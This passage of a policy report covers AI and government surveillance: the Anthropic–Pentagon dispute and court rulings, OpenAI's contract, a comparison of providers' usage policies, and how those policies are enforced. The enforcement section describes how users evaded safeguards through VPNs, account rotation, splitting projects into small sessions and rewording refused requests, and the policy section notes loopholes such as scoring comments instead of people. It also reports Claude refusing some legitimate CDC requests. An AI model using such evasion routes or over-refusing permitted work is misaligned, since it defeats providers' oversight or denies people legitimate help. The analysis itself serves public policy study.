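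A right to challenge a decision is also less useful to people who cannot find out how officials reached it. If software puts someone's consultation reply under the wrong theme, that person loses very little, but a similar mistake about a visa holder, such as treating a quotation in a post as an endorsement, could lead to detention. The visa holder would then have to show that the post meant something else, perhaps without knowing which post the software had flagged.

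## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance of Americans

It is mostly unclear whether the American monitoring software described so far uses a general-purpose assistant. The US government's plans for such assistants became a public issue in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and the Pentagon cut the company off. Two courts have since ruled differently on whether the Pentagon had the right to cut Anthropic off, and neither has ruled on whether the surveillance itself would be legal.

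### From a complaint by federal police to an ultimatum

The first public sign of trouble came in September 2025 and involved law enforcement rather than the military. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* summarises a report by the news site Semafor that Anthropic's usage policy was frustrating the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE. The policy barred customers from tracking a person's location or communications without consent. An administration official complained that Anthropic was making a moral judgment about how law enforcement agencies work. OpenAI's policy restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which might allow monitoring that is legal.

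The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had looser terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a special version of Claude, since March 2025. Its rules allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two bans. It could not see the Pentagon's requests or the risk scores that Claude Gov gave them.

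In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with an all-lawful-uses clause, which lets a government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the provider's own rules forbid it. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

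On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

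Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced on X that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. On 2 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote the memo that justified the designation. On the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about a draft contract to say that they were "very close", and Anthropic received the formal designation later that day.

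### What an agency can buy without a warrant

The word "lawful" matters because American agencies can buy information that they would need a warrant to demand. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a long record of someone's movements. But many phone apps also collect locations, and data brokers sell these records, including to the government. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), part of the Pentagon, bought access to Americans' GPS coordinates and followed their movements without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval.

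Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, quotes Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. Jain points out that an agency could in effect carry out mass surveillance by buying massive amounts of data and having AI analyse it, and that current law does not prohibit this.

Suppose an agency buys a month of location records for every phone in a city. The records contain no names, but a phone usually spends the night at its owner's home, and an address often leads to a name. Its other stops might include a mosque, a clinic, a union office and a demonstration. Ordinary software can do this matching. A language model could then read each resident's public posts and court records and write a page about their beliefs and associates. A human analyst needs some reason to spend an afternoon on one person, but an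 agency with a model might not need one. The agency would have a file on every resident without tapping a phone or searching a house, and all of its purchases would have been legal.

Anthropic gave the Pentagon two reasons for ruling out such uses. It argued that AI allows surveillance of Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about them than its user intended. Better models may stop collecting too much by mistake, but they would make the legal problem worse because an agency could infer more from the same purchased data.

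### A supplier's veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This argument is serious because voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but citizens have no vote on Anthropic's usage policy. A company that forbids surveillance now could later forbid something most voters want, when the military might depend on its model.

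Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but an officer in an emergency would have had to ask a company for permission.

Anthropic replied that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon and that it had never objected to particular operations. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. A supplier that offers to leave can veto only the use of its own product, which gives it little power as long as others sell comparable models. Hegseth himself told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors.

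His argument also assumes that elected officials have considered the question. The main law on intelligence surveillance dates from 1978, and Congress has not decided whether an agency may use a model to profile millions of people from purchased records. Courts have trouble settling this because people rarely learn that an agency has bought their data, and so have little basis to sue. Until someone sues, "lawful" in practice means whatever the agency's own lawyers have approved, as happened at the DIA. An all-lawful-uses clause therefore leaves much of the decision to those lawyers, who are also unelected.

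Anthropic's ban was still a poor substitute for a law. It protected only Americans, the company could not check whether the Pentagon obeyed it, and the Pentagon could get around it by using another company's model.

### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the break with Anthropic. It said its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were the same as Anthropic's, and that it had added another on high-stakes automated decisions. The full contract is not public, but OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the relevant clauses, including an amendment of 2 March that followed widespread criticism.

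The basic clause lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", a term Anthropic had refused to accept. The original text also prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information as consistent with these authorities". The authorities are the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, and several surveillance laws and policies. This wording could allow a programme with some constraints, and the Pentagon might not consider location records private once a broker is selling them.

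One of the listed authorities is Executive Order 12333, which presidents can change without Congress. It lets intelligence agencies collect communications abroad, including Americans' messages that they pick up incidentally. Mike Masnick, founder of the blog Techdirt, therefore argued that the agreement did allow domestic surveillance.

OpenAI says later rule changes would not loosen the contract, because it refers to surveillance laws and policies as they exist today. Jain saw nothing in the published text that would stop the Pentagon from changing its policies. The text gives the date of one directive, on autonomous weapons, but names the surveillance laws without specifying a version. If the contract does limit them to today's versions, the wording that does so is probably in a part OpenAI has not published.

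The March amendment is stronger. It bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". A former Pentagon official told The Intercept that "intentionally" was a "get out of jail free card". The government has long maintained that agencies may legally collect Americans' data while targeting foreigners, so an agency could analyse a great deal of it without any stated intention to watch Americans. But the word also has an innocent purpose. Without it, the Pentagon might break the contract by accident, because no user can be sure that a large foreign dataset contains no Americans.

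The term "U.S. persons" also leaves people out. In surveillance law it generally means citizens and permanent residents, so it would not cover foreign students on visas, such as many of those whose posts the government has reviewed.

The amendment also addresses purchased data, the largest gap in the original. It records the Pentagon's understanding that the ban covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This would rule out tracking like the DIA's, which the agency's lawyers considered legal, so on this point OpenAI obtained a limit that goes beyond the law. How much it covers depends on definitions that OpenAI has not published. For example, a file of phone locations without names is identifiable if the test is whether someone could work out the names, but perhaps not if the file itself must contain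 them.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would call it surveillance if a model compiled files on private citizens from government and commercial databases. Carson co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, and The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so neither is a neutral critic. The objection is still a good one, because OpenAI could answer it by publishing the definitions.

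OpenAI also reports that the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, had reportedly said that the contract did not cover work under Title 50, the part of US law that governs most intelligence activity. Jain replied that this left a gap, since the DIA also works under Title 10, which governs the military. If the Pentagon's affirmation is binding, it should exclude the whole DIA, which would partly answer Jain's objection by closing that gap.

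However, OpenAI does not quote a clause that excludes these agencies. Carson did not believe there was one, because it would keep OpenAI's models out of intelligence analysis in the war with Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, said OpenAI could clear this up only by releasing the contract. Mulligan told a questioner that she was not obliged to share the contract's language. She had also written that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to acquire or analyse commercially available data at scale, although a declassified government report from 2022 describes such collection. If OpenAI negotiated on that assumption, it may have understood "lawful" more narrowly than the Pentagon did.

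The remaining safeguard depends less on wording. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, where it runs its own safety software, including programs called classifiers that check for forbidden uses. OpenAI staff with security clearances also help the government use the system. This gives OpenAI a much better chance of noticing a breach than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. But a classifier that examines a table of phone locations may not be able to identify the phones' owners or who sold the data, much as Claude could not always determine what surveillance code was for. The cloud-only restriction is more relevant to weapons than to surveillance, because weapons may have to work without a connection.

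OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if it found a breach, though the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic might make it hesitate. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that under a presidential memo from June, suppliers need the government's approval before they disable, weaken or change a model that the military depends on. If this requirement covers the software around a model, OpenAI might need permission to tighten its own classifiers.

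### Judge Lin's rulings for Anthropic

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco it challenged the designation made under a 2010 law on military procurement, Trump's order to federal agencies, and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors. Lin blocked all three on 26 March, dismissing the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand a company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it (Duncan, *Judge Blocks Pentagon Order Branding Anthropic a National Security Risk*). But the ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and move to other providers by lawful means (Lin, 2026).

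On 27 August Lin gave a final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. The 2010 law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read this to mean covert acts, and Anthropic had argued over its terms openly. The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. It did not discuss less drastic measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, instead of from the official in charge of intelligence. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for telling contractors to stop all business with the company.

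Lin also found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public statements, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. Some of the best evidence was Michael's memo, which listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The government did not later act as if it feared Anthropic much. In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the NSA began using the company's new Mythos model.

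Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's staff testified that they could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government offered no evidence to contradict them, and its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, observers expected the government to appeal.

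### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

Anthropic challenged Hegseth's other designation, which rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning, which weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the Pentagon's access to AI during a war. The designation therefore stayed in force, although two weeks earlier Lin had blocked the one challenged in San Francisco.

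On 25 September a three-judge panel upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating further use of Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas warning of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

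Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Constantin's summary of her opinion, the 2018 law covers suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it. Henderson argued that the law's history concerned hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

The two courts may have disagreed partly because they applied different laws. The 2010 law requires a risk from an adversary, while the 2018 law covers sabotage or manipulation by any person. This difference cannot explain why they disagreed about retaliation, because the First Amendment applies equally under both laws. Lin treated Anthropic's public criticism as the reason for the punishment, whereas the majority in Washington accepted that the company's restrictions were reason enough.

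The danger Katsas described has some basis. Anthropic may be unable to switch off a deployed model, but a model trained to avoid certain tasks can refuse one at a bad moment. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. The Pentagon had a different version, and it tested each model before deployment, so it should catch many such refusals in advance. The danger is also much smaller for surveillance than for weapons, since a military operation would rarely fail because Claude had declined to profile Americans.

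At the hearing in May, Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The description is fair, but it also applies to OpenAI's models. The government had conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model, so the difference was that the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic.

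On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings for the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, and appeals courts refuse most requests of this kind.

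Even if Anthropic wins, it might not regain much of its Pentagon business. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had already moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers.

### The question neither court reached

Both cases were about the government's powers as a customer and whether it had used them to punish a critic. The judges could decide them without ruling on whether an agency may use a model to analyse purchased data on millions of Americans. Anthropic did not have to prove that the Pentagon was planning such analysis, and neither case was brought by people whose data an agency had bought.

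OpenAI says the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and did not plan to use OpenAI's models for it. If so, Anthropic's ban would have restricted the Pentagon little, so it is odd that the Pentagon fought it so hard. Hegseth's explanation was that no supplier should hold a veto. Another possibility is that the Pentagon defines "mass surveillance" more narrowly than Anthropic and wanted to keep the option of using purchased data.

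OpenAI's amendment fits Hegseth's explanation somewhat better, because the Pentagon accepted a limit on purchased data only three days after it broke with Anthropic. But words such as "deliberate" may have made that limit easy to accept. Anthropic's public criticism may have mattered more than either consideration, as Lin concluded.

Congress could settle the legal question by requiring a warrant for purchased data or by banning its analysis in bulk. A court could also settle it if someone managed to challenge a particular programme. For now, the limits beyond existing law come from suppliers' contracts. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon does not bind the FBI or ICE, which do far more domestic investigation than the Pentagon.

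## What providers' rules allow governments to do

A government office that opens an ordinary account accepts the provider's usage policy, a list of forbidden uses that binds every customer, rather than negotiating its terms as the Pentagon did. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) distinguishes these policies from model cards, which may list unsuitable uses but are not enforceable contracts, and from model behaviour policies, which govern what the model itself produces. For example, a developer can train a model to be polite without forbidding customers to make it rude. Similarly, Claude may carry out a request that breaks Anthropic's policy, as it often did for the Chinese and Iranian users, or refuse one that the policy allows.

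### Six providers and two open licences

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed rules on state surveillance. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Gizmodo reported that the policy's ban on tracking people without consent frustrated federal agencies in 2025. The ban now also covers online activities, movements and associations, and it applies to "analysis of previously collected data". That would include searching someone's old posts or the location records that data brokers sell.

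Anthropic's rules used to exclude nearly all police customers and now exclude particular tasks. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) allowed American agencies to do office work and some data analysis, such as searching for missing persons, and banned every other law enforcement application. *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) let police in more countries use Claude for tasks such as summarising documents, and added an explicit ban on finding content for a government to censor.

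In 2024 Anthropic prohibited all promotion of a party or political position. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. A ministry can therefore have Claude write a speech that supports its policy in the ministry's own name, but not posts by invented citizens who support it.

OpenAI relies more on knowing its customers. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using its services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence without the company's approval. They also ban classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits.

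Other providers have much shorter rules. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has one line on surveillance, which bans content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent". Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) has one sentence on privacy, and exempts the French company's open models and any product that runs on a customer's own machines.

Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the assistant Grok, is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI). SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) bind users to a separate acceptable use policy. That policy (SpaceXSI, 2026) bans espionage, stalking and doxing (publishing someone's private details), but does not mention surveillance, profiling, censorship or police.

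Meta's rules differ by product. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* applies to a model that people can download, and starts by banning users from violating the law or other people's rights. But Meta cannot see what people do with a downloaded model, as its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms, so the makers of the "Peer Review" protest monitor, which used an earlier Llama model, could ignore its rules. Meta can see more when customers use its newer models through its own service. ConductAtlas records that under the August 2026 terms for that service, Meta may keep requests and answers to look for violations.

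Somantix Ledger's *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms*, a newsletter item from 2026, reported that Meta had deleted six bans from the Meta AI chatbot's own terms, including those on social scoring and predictive policing. The deletion does not appear to have lifted the bans, because Somantix Ledger's *Vol26, Issue 12 Smaller Changes* reported that Meta had put all six into its global acceptable use policy.

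The Chinese open-weight models have the loosest terms. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, and Alibaba released the open-weight Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0. Both are standard open-source licences that set conditions on matters such as copyright notices but do not list forbidden uses. A police office can download one of these models and use it to profile critics without breaking the licence.

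| Rules | Watching and profiling people | Censorship | Propaganda | Police and security agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Nov 2026 | Ban on tracking without consent, surveillance tools, and scoring people without notice or consent | Ban on finding content for a government to censor | Ban on fake personas, hidden sponsors and tools for deceptive campaigns | Ban on suggesting whom to investigate, arrest or charge; legal research allowed |
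| OpenAI, Nov 2026 | Ban on profiling, social scoring and unauthorised monitoring of private information | No specific rule; general ban on interfering with human rights | Ban on deception, political campaigning and election interference | OpenAI's approval required |
| Google, Dec 2024 | Ban on tracking or monitoring without consent | No specific rule | Ban on deceptive claims about government or democratic processes | No specific rule |
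| Meta, Llama 4 | General ban on violating the law or others' rights | Same general ban | Ban on disinformation | Ban on espionage; agencies can request exceptions |
| SpaceXSI, Aug 2026 | Ban on stalking, doxing and violating privacy | No specific rule | Ban on fake accounts and false endorsements | No specific rule for police; ban on espionage |
| Mistral AI, Nov 2025 | Ban on content that invades privacy | No specific rule | Ban on deliberately misleading content | No specific rule for police |
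| DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 licences | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |

### Identity, activity, consent, law and rights

Providers' rules draw on five tests: who the customer is, what the customer does, whether the people affected have agreed, whether the use is legal, and whether it harms anyone's rights. Each test rules out some of the documented cases but not others.

OpenAI's approval requirement depends on the customer and the purpose. Treating police differently makes sense because, unlike market researchers, they can arrest the people they read about. But Chinese hospitals and tax bureaus also buy opinion monitoring, and a contractor who watches a hospital's critics might not need the approval that a police contractor would. Some customers will also lie about who they are, and an officer with a personal account can leave out the job title.

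Anthropic's rules depend more on what the customer does. Its ban on improving surveillance tools covers even the routine repairs to Arman, Iran's case-file system, though enforcing the ban requires somebody to recognise what Arman is. Censorship is harder to define. Anthropic forbids finding content to censor "on behalf of a government organization" but allows content moderation, as long as it does not serve a prohibited purpose. A Chinese platform that used Claude to find jokes about Xi Jinping could call this moderation, even though it would be censoring for the state. Almost every country also requires platforms to remove some content, such as death threats, and Anthropic's rules give no way to distinguish this from enforcing China's ban on creating "ethnic division".

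A rule requiring consent protects people from being watched without their knowledge, but it also protects a murder suspect, who won't agree to be watched. Taken literally, Google's rule would stop a detective from using its models to follow a suspect's movements, even with a warrant. Anthropic accepts this consequence, since its ban expressly includes "monitoring in law enforcement investigations". Such rules apply equally to a detective with a warrant and an officer hunting a critic, so honest police forces have a good reason to buy from another company. Governments can also make consent nearly meaningless. The US State Department, for example, tells student visa applicants to make their social media profiles public, and those who agree do so only because they want the visa.

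Lawfulness is the easiest test for a company to defend, because elected legislators and courts have supposedly settled the difficult questions. But it doesn't prevent abuse when the law itself is repressive. Iranian security units that profile dissidents may well be following Iranian law, and Chinese police can rely on the new ethnic unity law. A provider that served those countries and only considered whether a use was legal would have to accept both. Still, the test rules out some abuses. Mali's Lakana 360 no longer checks for a court order, so a provider could reject it as unlawful without deciding whether Mali is a democracy.

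Providers' rules about rights can prohibit a surveillance programme that is legal where it operates. OpenAI forbids interference with people's human rights, and Anthropic forbids police applications that "violate or impair" people's liberty. Every arrest impairs somebody's liberty, so Anthropic presumably means only unjustified arrests, and it has to judge which those are. The harm also tends to come after the model has finished its work, so Anthropic would see a briefing that Claude wrote but not an officer using it to threaten someone days later.

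### Exceptions for government customers

Anthropic may agree to different terms with a government if it judges that the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, as it stood in December 2025, lists what the company considers:

- whether its models suit the proposed task
- what the agency has legal authority to do
- how willing the agency is to keep talking to Anthropic
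- what safeguards exist against misuse and mistakes
- how much independent and democratic oversight the agency faces.

The last of these best distinguishes a parliament's research service from a secret police force. The list sets no minimum for any of them, so it is unclear whether strong safeguards could make up for weak oversight.

Anthropic gave foreign intelligence analysis by carefully selected agencies as an example of an exception to its rules. It said its bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations would remain. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a category in its safety framework that excluded its most capable models.

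A citizen who read only the public rules would have thought the Pentagon's terms considerably stricter than they were. Claude Gov's rules allowed offensive cyber operations, which Anthropic may not have considered "malicious". Their ban on mass surveillance also did not cover all domestic surveillance, since an agency could watch a single critic without breaking it.

OpenAI also grants exceptions case by case. In July 2026, it published principles for its work with police and security agencies. The principles apply to its existing Pentagon contract, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). In them, OpenAI defines domestic mass surveillance as a government's surveillance of its own population "or other people within its jurisdiction". This includes foreign students in the United States, whom the contract's term "U.S. persons" generally leaves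 out. The principles are OpenAI's own statement, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon has to follow the wider definition.

OpenAI's principles rule out domestic data collection or analysis that is "unauthorized or unconstrained". A programme authorised by statute and subject to a few limits would not break this rule, however many people it covered. But OpenAI also refuses to support retaliation against people for lawfully exercising their rights, or the inference of sensitive traits about identifiable people in order to disadvantage them. The rule on sensitive traits is the better protection because it does not depend on whether local law permits protest. It would cover an agency that used ChatGPT to work out who belonged to a banned religion and then denied them passports.

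OpenAI expects to favour democratic partners, but acknowledges that some important American allies may not fit "neatly within a democracy-based framework". Strategic alignment can count in their favour but should not decide the matter alone. The company hopes its decisions will form a body of precedent, like case law, but it promises to share them only inside the company. An exile from an allied monarchy may therefore never learn why OpenAI approved that government as a customer.

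Google can make exceptions where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harm, and almost any interior ministry would claim such benefits. Meta invites government agencies to email it about prohibited uses of Llama. TechRadar reported that Meta had already made an exception to its ban on military use and espionage by opening Llama to American national security agencies and their contractors. One early use was fairly harmless, with Oracle combining aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster.

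The company decides in every case, and it usually has a financial interest in approving the customer. OpenAI acknowledges that many of these questions belong to the democratic process. That position is reasonable where voters can change the government, but it does not help a company decide about a country where they can't.

### Instructions for the models themselves

Changing a contract does not automatically change how a model behaves. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, published in January 2026, that describes how the model should think and act. The constitution forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, whoever gives the order. In less extreme cases, Claude has to judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether the people in power gained it fairly, whether courts, elections or a free press can check them, and whether they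 act openly.

Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and officials to cooperate, and some of those people refused. Anthropic reasons that this check disappears if software does their work, so it wants Claude to be able to refuse as they could. This reasoning applies well to surveillance. The analysts whom the Chinese religious-affairs unit no longer needed may all have been loyal, but any of them could have had doubts. The constitution covers Claude's general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges in it that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

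OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Since late 2025 it has listed persecution and mass surveillance among the severe harms that OpenAI's models should never facilitate. It also tells the models to protect private information about individuals, even when some of it is available online.

Such instructions are easiest to follow when the user describes a coup or asks for a list of dissidents to arrest. A clerk's request to put this week's complaints in a table gives the model much less information about how the work will be used. The model usually can't check whether the people in the table consented or whether a court approved the project, and the request may not show which country it comes from. The model can request these details, but it can't verify the answers.

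### Ten thousand comments on a fuel tax

Suppose a finance ministry receives 10,000 signed comments on a planned fuel tax and uploads them to an ordinary account. It then makes five requests, each seeming to follow naturally from the last. The table shows how the main hosted services' rules would probably apply to each.

| Request | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI and Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
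| Main themes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sentiment by district | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Names of the most active critics | Depends on purpose | Probably forbidden | Unclear | Unclear |
| Sensitivity score for each critic | Forbidden without notice or consent | Forbidden | Unclear | Unclear |
| Recommended action | Forbidden for police decisions or intimidation | Forbidden for intimidation; approval needed for police purposes | Forbidden for intimidation | Depends on general bans on abuse or harassment |

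No provider prohibits using an AI assistant to find themes in public comments, as Britain's Consult tool does, and Anthropic expressly allows "aggregated or anonymized analysis". Consent is not a problem because the commenters wanted the ministry to read what they wrote.

**Sentiment by district.** District averages are still aggregates. With 200 districts, the ministry would have about 50 comments from each. If it asked for averages by village instead, some villages might have only one or two comments, and the average would reveal what a particular person thinks. None of these policies sets a minimum group size. The wording of the request also matters, because Anthropic bans systems that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Labelling a comment's author as angry might count as emotion recognition, though labelling the comment as for or against the tax does not.

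When the ministry asks for a list of the most active critics, the request moves from opinions to people. The ministry may have a good reason, such as inviting the best-informed opponents to a hearing. Anthropic forbids compiling personal information in order to "harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm", so whether the list is allowed could depend on whether it is meant for a hearing or a police visit. Anthropic also bans tracking people's online activities without consent. People who signed their comments agreed to let officials read them, but probably not to let officials rank them as opponents. It is unclear whether counting their comments amounts to tracking.

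OpenAI bans classifying individuals by their social behaviour, with no exception for good purposes, and the ban seems to cover a list of leading critics. The ministry could reply that it was counting comments rather than classifying people. Google's rule covers tracking and monitoring, which normally mean something more continuous than making one list. SpaceXSI and Mistral prohibit invasions of privacy, but it is hard to argue that reading a signed letter to a ministry invades the writer's privacy.

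OpenAI's rules most clearly forbid giving people a sensitivity score, since they ban social scoring outright. Anthropic forbids scoring people on trustworthiness or social behaviour "without notification or their consent". If notification is enough, a ministry could comply by adding a sentence at the bottom of its web page, much as US immigration officials told "EVERYONE" to be on notice. A ministry could also ask the model to score each comment instead of each person, then average the scores by author and get nearly the same result.

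**Recommended action.** Nobody would object if an AI assistant recommended answering a critic's question about bus fares. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all prohibit intimidation, which would cover a recommendation to summon the critic for a "talk". Anthropic also forbids recommending that police investigate the person, even if an officer makes the final decision. A recommendation to cut someone's fuel subsidy falls under Anthropic's rules for high-risk decisions, which require that a qualified person review the decision and that the citizen be told AI was involved. OpenAI also requires human review before a customer automates such a decision, and Google requires human supervision. An official who wants to punish critics can meet the review requirement by reading the recommendation and approving it.

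At each step, a ministry that downloaded Llama 4 would mainly have to consider the law, especially its own country's, and other people's rights. The licences for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 would not stop it at any step.

The ministry might not need a model for the third request. It probably already has a file with each commenter's name, district and view of the tax, which it used to calculate sentiment by district. An official can sort that file by name in a spreadsheet and see who objected most often.

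## How well providers enforce their rules

A ban on profiling critics does little unless the provider notices a customer doing it. The provider can detect this at sign-up, when the model receives a request, when monitoring software checks the traffic, or when an investigator reads the account's history. These checks use different information, so an official who gets past one may still be caught by another. In the documented cases, the checks caught people, but often only after the work had become routine.

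### Opening an account

OpenAI and Anthropic block access from certain countries, but Iran's propaganda officials got around the blocks with VPNs and foreign phone numbers. Anthropic also found a Russian team that routed its traffic through rented servers.

Ordinary people in Iran and China also need a VPN to use Claude, so VPN use does little to distinguish an officer from a student. Anthropic does not mention that the Malian consultant or the Kenyan operator evaded country blocks, so stricter blocks would probably not have stopped either of them.

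A phone number also does little to identify the person using an account. The Awami League supporter in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and the Iranian who developed spyware used free accounts in 16 one-person organisations. Providers could ask for company documents or a passport, but people also lie about their employers. A Chinese weapons developer posed as a manufacturer in the US defence sector. In a criminal case, a hacker spent about three weeks using a stolen API key, a password that lets software use an account. An identity check would have confirmed the victim's identity. Strict checks would also create a list of users' real names, which could endanger dissidents if it leaked.

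### Refusals

The model can refuse a request before any harm happens, but it usually has to decide based on only the current conversation and the files the user supplies. This is why dividing a project into small sessions works so well for avoiding refusals.

Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from the Iranian spyware developer. That sounds high, but a user can reword a request and try again. If each new wording had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts would be:

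1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

In practice, a user's repeated attempts are not independent. A model that has recognised the purpose may keep refusing, but the user can learn from each refusal what to leave out. Refusals are probably more likely to slow a persistent user than to stop one, though repeated refusals can also draw attention to the account.

Existing tests of political requests are a poor guide to how often a model would agree to do a police office's work. The Oversight Board asked for protest flyers and limericks, but a police office supplies a batch of articles, a template and an instruction to play an analyst. Such instructions probably matter, because an authoritarian system prompt strongly affected most of the models in *AuAu*. A more useful test would divide a whole monitoring job into ordinary tasks and measure how much of it each model completed.

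Training models to refuse more political requests could also hurt people who criticize their governments. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a flyer against Xi Jinping in the Oversight Board's test, yet Claude wrote daily briefings on Xi's critics for a Chinese security office.

### Classifiers

Classifiers, the monitoring programs that OpenAI also uses for the Pentagon, can check all of a provider's traffic. Users can't negotiate with them the way the operators of the Malaysian platform did with Claude.

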